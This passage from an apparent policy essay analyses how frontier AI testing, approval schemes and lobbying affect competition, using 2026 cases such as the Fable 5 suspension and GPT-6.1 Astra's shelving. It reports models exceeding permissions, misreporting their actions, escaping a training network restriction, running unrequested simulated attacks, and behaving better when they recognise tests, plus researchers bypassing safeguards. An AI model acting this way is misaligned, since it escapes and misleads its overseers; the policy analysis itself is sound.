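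National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that a US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, which had used its export control powers. Officials normally use these powers to restrict what companies send abroad, but giving a foreigner access to a technology inside the country can also count as an export. This was the first known use of the powers on a particular frontier model. The order concerned foreigners, but Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, instead of trying to sort its customers by nationality.

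Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed the order that offers developers a voluntary review and disclaims mandatory licensing. But that disclaimer applied to the new review programme. It left in place older powers such as export controls, including the one that mattered here, which was outside the AI rules.

The bad result came from researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, according to a later Anthropic statement published by MLex (2026). Financial Express' *Why did US restrict Claude Fable?* says Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was reportedly involved in taking the matter to senior officials. Anthropic reportedly resisted a request for a fix because it disputed the problem's severity. In *US Govt Orders Anthropic To Suspend Foreign Access To Fable 5*, the company said that the demonstration exposed only a few minor,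 known software flaws, and that other public models could find them without anyone bypassing their safeguards.

The controls lasted 18 days. On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Republic World, *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*). Access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Mythos 5 came back at first only for American organisations.

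For those 18 days, Fable 5 in practice needed approval that no AI statute required. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wanted a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

It's hard to tell whether the suspension was a false fail. If Anthropic described the demonstration accurately, an attacker could have used another model and the suspension prevented little harm. But a method demonstrated on minor flaws might also work on serious ones, so an attacker might have been able to do more than the demonstration showed. The approval doesn't settle the question either. Officials might have approved the model because Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards, or because they had come to agree with the company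 about the risk.

Anthropic could keep selling Claude Opus 4.8 and its other models throughout. A start-up with a single model would have had nothing to sell and, at the $30 million a month assumed earlier for an entrant, would have spent about $18 million while it waited.

### GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Astra and Muse

GPT-6 Astra had what sounds like a worse result, but OpenAI began releasing it two days after announcing that result. On 1 September, the company announced that it had rated the model "Critical" for hacking, the highest level in its safety framework (*Path to Astra*, September 2026). Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* says that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to attack well-protected systems without a person directing each step. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios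 reported that OpenAI would limit the full abilities to a small group of testers.

The result may have delayed the release by a few weeks. On 7 August OpenAI said that it could not rule out a Critical rating, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026). The release began 27 days later, but OpenAI would have needed some of that time for ordinary preparation.

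A Critical rating did not amount to a failing grade, because OpenAI could respond to it by restricting what customers got. The company chose those restrictions, but California's law required it to keep any safeguards it had promised in its framework.

OpenAI was stricter with the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October but shelved over safety concerns. News of the decision came out on 28 September. In tests, the model sometimes carried on with a task without asking for permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, or gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It had also become less likely to give up when a task was difficult. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, describes a trade-off and says the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

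Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that, after shelving the release, OpenAI would look for the cause of the problem and keep refining the underlying model, which could help shape later versions of GPT-6. OpenAI was still selling GPT-6 Astra, so the cancellation cost it only the extra revenue from a better model. A company with no earlier model to sell would have found the same decision much harder.

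OpenAI also made the decision while its safety record was getting a lot of attention. According to Mint, another OpenAI model got past a network restriction during training on 20 September and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring software alerted the company after 15 minutes, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the run. OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The attention may have made the company less willing to release a borderline model.

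Meta also delayed its Muse model, over what Mark Zuckerberg called safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026). He mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, so he had a reason to present it as proof that companies can restrain themselves. Without the test results, the delay is weak evidence of how a failed test affects a release.

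| Model | Bad result | Who decided | Delay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Researchers got round its safeguards | Commerce Department | 18 days | Back on sale |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical rating for hacking | OpenAI | Under four weeks at most | Released with limits |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Exceeded its permissions and misreported its actions | OpenAI | Indefinite | Release cancelled, development continued |
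| Muse | Safety and security concerns | Meta | Unclear | Delayed |

### Who was held back, and for how long

Established companies developed all four models, and none of the frontier AI laws directly stopped a release. The Commerce Department used a power meant for other purposes, and OpenAI and Meta made their own decisions. The losses were also much smaller than the complete write-off of a training run, which is the outcome that makes the failure argument so powerful. Fable 5's developer lost 18 days of sales. OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra, but it kept the model and could use it in later work.

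The kind of failure may partly explain the difference. OpenAI could keep GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability from most customers by refusing their requests, and a company can often strengthen safeguards in weeks. GPT-6.1 Astra's problem was its behaviour during ordinary work, which a filter on users' requests would not fix. This pattern rests on only one model of each kind, but if it holds, bad results on behaviour will cause longer delays than bad results on ability, at least for closed models.

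There is no clear public case of a test stopping an entrant. This is only weak evidence against the fear that testing is already keeping newcomers out. A start-up that dropped a model would not have to publish anything about it, and an entrant whose models are a year behind the leaders can more easily show that they lack dangerous abilities. Also, no entrant in these countries had to pass a test under an approval statute. The cases do show that a company with other models to sell can survive a failure fairly comfortably, but an entrant may not be able to.

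### Whether the tests can support a pass mark

An approval law would have to turn test results into a yes or a no, and the tests of GPT-6 Astra show how hard that would be. The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version without OpenAI's filters for hacking requests. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model completed a simulated supply-chain attack, tampering with software that the targets relied on, although nobody had asked for the attack and the targets were outside the task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026).

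Both models would have failed under a limit of 5 per cent, only Astra under a limit of 10 per cent, and neither under a limit of 30 per cent. No law specifies which limit to use. The institute also ran the tests entirely in simulation, and the figure might have been much lower with OpenAI's filters switched on. A regulator concerned with ordinary customers would want the filters on, while one worried about stolen weights would want them off, so the two could reach opposite decisions about the same model even if both used sound tests.

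Even with an agreed set-up and pass mark, some borderline results would depend on chance. Suppose a model fails if it does something dangerous in more than 10 per cent of test runs. A test with few runs would often fail a model whose true rate is 8 per cent, or pass one whose true rate is 12 per cent.

| True rate | Wrong result in 50 runs | Wrong result in 500 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | Fails 21% of the time | Fails 5% of the time |
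| 12% | Passes 44% of the time | Passes 9% of the time |

Extra runs usually cost little, so a developer or regulator can reduce this kind of error. Deciding how many attempts an attacker would make is harder. If a model succeeds in a share p of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success, 100 attempts will produce at least one success 87 per cent of the time. Two testers measuring the same ability could therefore report 2 per cent and 87 per cent. The 87 per cent figure is more relevant to an attacker who can retry unnoticed, and the 2 per cent figure to one who will be caught after a single failure.

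More runs do not help if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), Anthropic reported that the model's answers sometimes included remarks that the situation looked like a test. If a model recognises a share r of the tests, the measured rate of bad behaviour is

m = (1 − r) × p + r × s,

where p is its normal rate and s its rate in the tests it recognises. Take a model that misbehaves 20 per cent of the time in ordinary use, recognises 60 per cent of the tests and behaves perfectly in those. The measured rate is 8 per cent, so it passes at a 10 per cent pass mark, and running the same tests ten thousand times would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

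A test could also wrongly fail a safe model. A model rewarded in training for winning simulated hacking contests might attack more freely in a test than it would in a real network. But regulators can't dismiss simulated attacks as harmless, because they don't always stay simulated. The break-in at Hugging Face began in a test of OpenAI's models.

### False fails and false passes

Measurement problems seem more likely to produce false passes than false fails. A model that breaks into a practice system has shown that it can, but a model may fail to break in only because the testers gave it poor tools or too few attempts. Bad behaviour in a test is also fairly good evidence of a problem, while a model may behave well because it detected that it was being tested. Regulators should therefore trust bad results more than good ones, and a model that passes still needs monitoring after release.

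False fails come more from the conclusions people draw from correct measurements. Amazon's researchers had got round Fable 5's safeguards, but the dispute was about how much harm this would allow, given what other models could already do. A more accurate test of the safeguards would not have settled that, because the answer depends on attackers, defenders and competing products. With a published pass mark, Anthropic would have known what it had to fix, but a badly chosen pass mark would hold back harmless models as reliably as dangerous ones.

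A response between full release and a ban reduces the harm from either releasing a dangerous model or blocking a safe one. OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities and could go on selling the model for other work. Customers lost some useful security tools if the Critical rating was too harsh, but if it was right, the restriction made the abilities harder for most attackers to reach. A temporary suspension such as Fable 5's is also easier to correct than a permanent refusal, if somebody reviews it quickly. Neither restricting nor suspending a model works once the developer has released its weights.

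## Who sets the tests and who carries them out

GPT-6 Astra's results in the simulated attacks would count as a pass under one limit and a failure under another. Someone with an interest in the result could shut out a rival by choosing the limit, without making the test more expensive. If passing a test matters more than paying for it, regulatory capture would do the most harm in the choice of limits.

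American proposals from 2025 and 2026 differ widely on who should have power over testing: an industry-funded body, federally licensed private verifiers, an intelligence agency, or certifiers whom the developer may ignore.

### A standards body that the industry pays for

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposed an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, one of the developers the body would test. FINRA is a private body that regulates Wall Street, funded by the industry and supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that he wanted the proposed body to start work before the end of the year.

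Most of the money would come from AI companies, because good technical staff and large-scale testing are expensive. The board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers, though Hassabis doesn't say who would appoint them. The body would write the tests, working with federal agencies and the national laboratories on the national security tests. A model would count as "Frontier-class" if it scored high enough on the body's benchmarks, regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights were open. At first, developers would share such models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

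A benchmark threshold doesn't become outdated the way a fixed compute threshold does, and it exempts start-ups whose models are behind the frontier. But today's leaders would have more influence over the tests than later arrivals. Hassabis wants the body to develop its first tests in consultation with the frontier developers, and to write secret tests only when it has the technical capacity. Developers of closed models might then treat filters on a company's own servers as a normal safeguard, even though open-weight models can't have this safeguard once people download them. This could happen without any intent to harm open developers, because people tend to design tests around the systems they know. The open-source representatives could object, but the rest of the board could outvote them.

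Hassabis would also let the body coordinate a slowdown among frontier developers if the danger became serious enough. The American Conservative's fear of a cartel applies more to this power than to the tests, because it would let competitors agree to compete less. Federal supervisors would have to judge whether a slowdown was for safety or for profit, even though it could easily be for both.

The essay proposes no procedure for appeals. In FINRA's own system, a firm can appeal from a hearing panel to an internal council, then to the SEC and then to a federal court, which can take years. A firm contesting a fine may be able to wait that long, but a developer whose lead lasts four months would lose it long before the court ruled.

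### Licensed verifiers for the largest developers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would leave most testing to private "independent verification organizations". Only a "very large" developer would have to hire one, meaning a developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $5 billion in revenue over the previous three years and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending over the same period, would need a yearly audit of whether it had followed its own safety framework, much as in Illinois.

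A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers. Each applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan with the benchmarks and methods it meant to use. The verifier would therefore write the test, and the government would approve it. The standard is loose. It requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two honest verifiers could easily disagree about that because both are hard to measure.

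The verifier would report at least every six months. The developer would then have 14 days to say how it planned to correct any weaknesses, and the verifier would have another seven to say whether the plan was adequate. The developer could still release the model if the verifier thought the plan was inadequate. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and only the Secretary could then suspend the model.

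Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that this lets a company decide whether to release a dangerous model when it has a strong incentive to do so. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, sees an advantage in relying on private specialists, who have more expertise and capacity, and in limiting the department to licensing and emergencies.

The bill requires rules on conflicts of interest, but a developer would choose its own verifier and presumably pay it. Suppose a verifier expects $100 million in future fees from one client, and a harsh report has a 20 per cent chance of losing that client. The harsh report then costs the verifier $20 million on average. If its licence is worth $300 million and a lenient report has a 2 per cent chance of leading to the loss of that licence, the lenient report costs only $6 million on average. The bill does require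 the government to revoke the licence of a verifier whose approved models turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had warned of the problem. But catastrophes are rare, so a lenient verifier could stay in business for a long time.

A provisional emergency order could last up to 45 days, and the developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request and prove that adequate evidence supported the order. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. A developer could challenge it in the federal district court in Washington, which could overturn it if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Each order would have to describe the danger and the conditions for ending the suspension.

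Under these rules, Anthropic would have had more information in June 2026, when it received a letter that gave no specific details of the government's concern. The bill would also make these orders the only way for the government to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials who cited a lesser danger might still be able to use export controls.

The appeal would protect a small company less than it appears to. The Secretary who issued the order would choose the hearing officer, and courts could hear only constitutional claims against a provisional order until a final one replaced it. A wrongly suspended start-up with expenses of $30 million a month could spend $45 million before it reached a judge.

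The bill, H.R. 9925, was still pending in early December 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced it on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed in September that it had gone to two committees. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a rewrite that would let stronger state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), but ten days later she had not released the full text. Bills lapse when a Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will have to introduce it again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers.

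### Review by the government itself

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants government staff to do the tests. In a June 2026 statement from his office, he said that a purely voluntary system would let AI "remain the Wild West". On 10 November he and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would write the regulations and developers would give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The NSA would examine whether a model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

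The NSA would have 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension. A developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying the model, which would give the NSA something close to a veto. But the developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. For the start-up that spends $30 million a month, a 60-day delay would cost up to $60 million, or half that if its staff and chips could do useful work in the meantime.

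Gottheimer says outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. The point about clearances is strong for tests involving hacking and weapons, because a tester may need secret information to know what would help an attacker. A government reviewer also doesn't need to please a client. However, the NSA's main expertise is in electronic spying and computer security, so it would have to borrow or hire biologists. A government reviewer also knows which companies the president likes, which creates a risk of political favouritism that a private assessor might avoid.

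Dario Amodei's proposal would go further than Gottheimer's. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block a release from its first day.

### Certifiers and registered auditors in California

Two California measures from 2025 are meant to create a market for trustworthy assessors. SB 813, as introduced, would have the state's Attorney General approve private organisations to certify AI models. Each organisation would write its own plan for reducing risks and apply it to developers that volunteered. Certification would help a developer defend itself in lawsuits over injury or property damage. A developer that failed certification could still release its model, but without that protection.

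AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state, which would publish a register of them and accept complaints about their conduct. The bill doesn't set tests or decide which models pass. It would make dishonest auditors easier to identify, and newcomers could use the register to find auditors they might not otherwise know.

SB 813 gives developers a reason to look for the most lenient certifier, because the legal protection is the same whoever grants it. The government could withdraw its approval of a certifier, but only after noticing that the certifier's standards had slipped. The bill threatens competition less than a rule requiring approval before sale, since a newcomer that couldn't find a certifier could still sell its model, though it would be at a disadvantage if customers or insurers insisted on a certificate.

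| Design | Who pays | Who writes the test | Who can refuse a release | Who hears appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | Mostly the industry | The body, at first in consultation with developers | At first nobody, later the body | Not specified |
| FRONTIER Act | Presumably the developer | The verifier, with federal approval of its plan | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | A hearing officer, then federal courts |
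| Gottheimer's bill | Presumably taxpayers | The NSA, under Commerce regulations | In effect the NSA, if it meets its deadline | Presumably the ordinary courts |
| SB 813, as introduced | Presumably the developer | The certifier, with state approval of its plan | Nobody | In effect, another certifier |

### What FINRA's record suggests

Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reported growing support for Hassabis's idea and asked whether it was a good one. FINRA has supervised American brokerage firms since 2007, mostly with money from those firms, so its record offers some evidence.

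FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, failed badly in the case of Allen Stanford, whose companies sold about $7 billion of fraudulent certificates of deposit before they collapsed in 2009. A review that FINRA commissioned that year found that it had received several warnings between 2003 and 2005 and had not investigated them properly. FINRA may have gone easy on a member, but the SEC, a public agency with no fees to lose, did no better. The SEC's inspector general found that staff in its Fort Worth office had suspected a Ponzi scheme since 1997. The case suggests that both kinds of regulator can ignore a serious warning, and it gives little reason to prefer one over the other.

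Evidence on everyday discipline is also mixed. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) found that about 7 per cent of advisers had a record of misconduct, and that they were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. FINRA could have barred more of them from the industry. However, these figures could be calculated only because FINRA publishes advisers' records, and many public regulators are less open. An AI standards body that published every result, including failures, would be easier to check for favouritism.

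FINRA's membership fell from about 5,000 firms in 2007 to about 3,300 in 2023. People who worry about barriers to entry can cite this decline, since small brokerages complain about the cost of compliance. But the financial crisis, falling commissions and online trading also hurt small firms in those years, so it's unclear from the figures how much of the decline FINRA caused.

An AI version of FINRA would be more vulnerable to its largest members. Few of FINRA's thousands of members could damage its budget by withholding funds, but if five developers each paid a fifth of an AI body's costs, any one of them could, at least while membership was voluntary. The body would also hire from those five companies, and its staff might hope to return to them at much higher pay.

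American courts may require some public control. In 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. An AI body that could keep a model off the market would probably need similar government review of its decisions. This would give developers an appeal but lengthen the wait.

Public agencies pay much less than AI companies, so they struggle to hire people who can test a frontier model. An agency without its own experts has to rely on the developer's explanation of the results. It could then be captured without any bribe or promise of a job, through what James Kwak called cultural capture. In this respect, a well-funded industry body might be more independent in practice than an underfunded public one.

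### Is METR independent of Anthropic?

A nonprofit can also be too close to the companies it tests, as critics have said of METR and Anthropic. METR relies on donations, which have included money from the Audacious Project, a philanthropic fund run by the conference organisation TED. It says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. However, it has used free model access and computing credits from developers, which a company could withdraw after an unwelcome report.

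Some assessors also have personal connections to developers. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, worked at OpenAI, as did several founders of Anthropic, and many people at METR and Anthropic share the same worries about AI. They may trust one another's judgement more than they should. But few people outside these circles know how to test a frontier model, so an assessor with no connections to the industry might have little relevant skill.

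None of this shows that Anthropic has paid METR for a result or persuaded it to change one. METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of its models sabotaging the company's work. It agreed with the overall conclusion but criticised some of the arguments. Either an honest reviewer or one friendly to Anthropic might have written that, so the review doesn't show whether Anthropic influenced METR.

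As worded, the ban on money from companies and executives wouldn't exclude a donor who owned a large number of Anthropic shares. METR could answer this part of the charge by publishing its donors' main holdings in AI companies. A better check would be for METR and an unconnected assessor to test the same models without seeing each other's findings. If METR was consistently more lenient towards Anthropic's models than towards OpenAI's, and the other assessor was not, critics would have evidence of bias.

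The charge matters more if METR's opinion becomes legally important. Its reports can currently embarrass a developer but can't stop a release. A verifier under the FRONTIER Act would have to show the government that it was independent, report its funding sources and certify that it had no conflicts of interest.

### When there are too few assessors

Even an honest assessor with low fees can keep newcomers out if it has no time to test their models. Axios reports that testers already have trouble keeping up with frontier models. The American and European laws on frontier models don't require approval before release, so there is no queue to measure, but a simple calculation shows how one could form.

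Suppose a single body tests models one at a time and can complete μ assessments a year, while developers submit λ models. The share of its capacity in use is ρ = λ ÷ μ. If models arrive at random and some take much longer to assess than others, the average wait before an assessment starts is

W = ρ ÷ (μ − λ) years.

The table assumes that the body can complete 40 assessments a year. The last column applies to the newcomer described earlier, which has a $1 billion training run and loses about $33 million for each month it waits.

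| Models submitted a year | Capacity in use | Average wait | Newcomer's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 1.3 weeks | $10 million |
| 32 | 80% | 5.2 weeks | $40 million |
| 36 | 90% | 11.7 weeks | $90 million |
| 38 | 95% | 24.7 weeks | $190 million |

The newcomer expected a profit of $50 million before paying $8 million for tests. At 32 submissions a year, it would enter with only $2 million to spare. At 36, it would stay out, even though the fee was the same and the body could handle every model it received. Four parallel teams with the same total capacity would reduce the 11.7-week wait only to about ten weeks.

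Newcomers wait much longer if incumbents can go first. Suppose 30 of the 36 models come from established developers with priority contracts, and six from newcomers. The incumbents would then wait less than five weeks on average, and the newcomers about 47. This can happen without anyone intending it, because assessors prefer regular customers. Long contracts have a similar effect, since evaluators who work full time inside one company, as Accenture's will at Anthropic, can't test anyone else's model.

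Spare capacity can greatly shorten waits. With 36 models to assess each year, the average wait would fall from nearly twelve weeks to less than three if the body could complete 50 assessments a year instead of 40. Some staff would then be idle at times, which may look wasteful to whoever pays for them but would cost much less than the delays.

The FRONTIER Act deals with part of this problem. The duty to hire a verifier would begin only a year after the government first licenses one that has room for a client, and federal auditors would report every year on the number of verifiers, their capacity and the barriers to entering their market. But a developer that crossed the threshold later might have only 90 days to find a verifier. If all of them were busy, it would risk a penalty of up to $1 million a day. That developer would have billions in revenue, so the problem would affect a fast-growing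 challenger more than a start-up.

A deadline for testing limits how long developers must wait but can weaken the test. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, examined a plan for federal tests that would let developers release a model if the tests weren't finished in time. It noted that such a requirement is only as strong as the agency's capacity to do the testing. Gottheimer's bill has the same weakness. An industry that wanted lenient oversight could lobby for a small agency budget without objecting to the tests.

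The institute also pointed out that there are only about five frontier developers, so the government might assess them faster and more independently than a new private industry could. This is a good argument for public testing at the present scale, but it would weaken if many more companies reached the frontier or if each released models more often.

### Safeguards against a captured test

The strongest evidence for making auditors independent of the companies they inspect comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with several hundred factories in Gujarat, India. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and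 had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

Random assignment would remove the verifier's incentive to be lenient in the earlier example, because the verifier could no longer lose a client by writing a harsh report. Smokestack readings, though, are easier to repeat than judgements about catastrophic risk. And with only three or four qualified assessors, each would soon be assigned to the same developer again. A law could still easily combine random assignment with the FRONTIER Act's licences.

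Pooled fees can help or hurt newcomers depending on how the companies share the bill. Suppose an assessment body costs $200 million a year, five incumbents each spend $20 billion on research computing, and a newcomer spends $216 million, as Z.ai did. The newcomer would owe $33 million if the companies split the bill equally, but only about $430,000 if they paid in proportion to their spending. The government would have to collect the money as a compulsory levy, so that no company could threaten to withdraw its contribution after a bad result.

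A regulator should publish the pass mark, the attack methods it expects a model to withstand and the safeguards it gives credit for, but keep the exact questions secret. Newcomers could then prepare without contacts at the regulator, and developers couldn't train their models on the answers. People without a stake in current models should approve these criteria, after hearing from open-weight developers and companies that are still below the frontier.

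Rules that set deadlines for assessors should also set a sensible outcome for when an assessor misses one. Automatic approval could release a dangerous model, while an automatic hold would punish the developer for the assessor's delay. For a closed model, a limited release to vetted customers would give the developer some income while testing continued.

Appeals should go quickly to people who had no part in the original decision. Suppose an assessor wrongly fails 10 per cent of safe models and wrongly passes 10 per cent of dangerous ones. If a failed developer can demand one fresh test and release the model if it passes, the share of safe models that stay blocked falls to 1 per cent, but the share of dangerous models released rises to 19 per cent. If two new assessors must both agree to overturn the failure, 1.9 per cent of safe models stay blocked and 10.9 per cent of dangerous ones are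 released, which is a much better trade-off. The calculation assumes that the assessors' mistakes are independent, which they would not be if the assessors shared the same methods or training. Each appeal would also take two more assessors away from other models waiting to be tested.

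## What AI companies have lobbied for and against

An established developer that wanted to use safety rules against its rivals would ask for ones that hurt them more than itself. A developer that wanted to avoid regulation would oppose strict rules or propose mild ones instead, which is also regulatory capture if it succeeds at the public's expense. AI companies' letters, endorsements and donations since 2023 provide some evidence of both motives.

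### SB 1047 and its opponents

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to grant and revoke licences for AI projects above a certain level of capability. Under his proposal, developers would have to meet safety standards and accept independent audits. He added that new rules shouldn't hold back smaller companies or open-source developers. Two months later Dario Amodei asked the Senate Judiciary Committee for a "testing and auditing regime", as The American Conservative recounts.

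Licensing can shut out newcomers more easily than any other kind of rule, so critics would expect an incumbent to ask for it. But OpenAI was less keen on the laws legislators actually drafted. Eight days after the hearing, Altman said the company might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the draft AI Act, though he soon withdrew the remark. In 2024, OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047.

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced that bill in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and be able to promptly shut down the training and every copy under its control. Before release, it would have had to assess the model and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass-casualty weapons or an attack on infrastructure causing at least $500 million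 in damage. It could not have released a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Yearly outside audits would have started in 2026.

The final text of SB 1047 set a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat, and up to 30 per cent for later ones. For a run that used $500 million of compute, the maximums would have been $50 million and $150 million. SB 53, which California later enacted, caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

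OpenAI wrote to California State Senator Scott Wiener in August 2024 that his bill, SB 1047, would slow innovation and drive talent out of the state, and that frontier safety was a matter for Congress. Google and Meta also opposed the bill, and Meta had particular reason to worry because it released open-weight models. The investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator campaigned against it on behalf of start-ups and open-source developers.

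Anthropic changed its position on SB 1047, California's AI safety bill. In July 2024 it offered support only if the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, amended it. The company wanted the state to punish developers mainly after a catastrophe, instead of enforcing precautions in advance, and to drop a planned state agency called the Frontier Model Division. On 15 August Wiener removed the division and a penalty for perjury, and narrowed the state's power to sue before any harm. Six days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but added that "we are not certain of this". Elon Musk, who runs xAI, called the choice a tough decision and said California should probably pass the bill.

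California's legislature passed SB 1047 by large majorities, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, whether or not they were used in risky settings, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous.

The opposition of OpenAI, Google and Meta to SB 1047 counts against the claim that incumbents want costly safety rules to keep out rivals. The bill would have imposed tests, audits and large penalties on any challenger that spent more than $100 million on a model. The three companies may have expected it to cost them more than they would gain from deterring challengers. They may also have hoped for a federal rule that they could influence more easily. Musk's support for the bill also counts against the claim, since xAI was a challenger little more than a year old and the cluster it was building would soon have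 brought it under the bill. However, he was also in a legal fight with OpenAI, which the bill would have burdened.

The companies' lobbying fits a wish to weaken regulation better than a wish to use it to keep out competitors. Anthropic's amendments made SB 1047 milder, although the company argued that safety practice was too new for legislators to prescribe. Newsom said he vetoed the bill because it focused on the largest and most expensive models, but he later signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. SB 53 left out the shutdown duty, the outside audits and the ban on unsafe releases, which the companies had more reason to dislike than the threshold. Lobbying is not the only possible explanation for these changes, because Newsom asked a group of experts for advice after the veto and their recommendations guided SB 53.

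### Support for laws that had already passed

In August 2025, while SB 53 was before the legislature, OpenAI (2025) wrote to Governor Newsom, warning against a "patchwork" of state rules and asking California to align its rules with national and global standards. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company lobbied against the bill. OpenAI argued that large firms could absorb the costs but "early-stage teams often cannot". The revenue threshold in the final law largely addresses that objection.

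A year later, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. OpenAI had earlier lobbied against SB 53, so for that bill the claim can be true only of its later position. Supporting an existing law doesn't add to a company's obligations, though it may make repeal harder.

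Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the final vote, when its support could still affect the result. But it already published a safety framework, so the law required little new work. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* criticizes Anthropic for then writing a compliance framework for the state that was separate from its own safety policy. A company that can comply by writing a separate document gives up little by backing the law.

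Anthropic was less supportive of the original RAISE Act, which would have banned unsafe releases. In June 2025 its co-founder Jack Clark called the bill too broad and said its fines could endanger smaller companies. That December, Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the softer version that had been agreed.

### One national rule, or none

Companies can also weaken state laws by persuading Congress to override them (pre-emption). On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Amodei had publicly opposed the moratorium, which would have blocked state rules without creating federal ones. According to Broadband Breakfast, the president then issued an executive order that cut some broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws and set up a task force to sue states. Platformer reports that administration officials pressed Republican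 legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop safety bills. The administration may have done this out of conviction, without any company asking.

The clearest industry lobbying for pre-emption comes from the trade association CCIA, whose members include Google and Meta. According to Keith, its president, Matt Schruers, told a panel in December 2026 that inconsistent rules are especially costly for small businesses. The state frontier laws exempt nearly all small businesses, though his point may hold for privacy or age-verification laws. CCIA also estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI.

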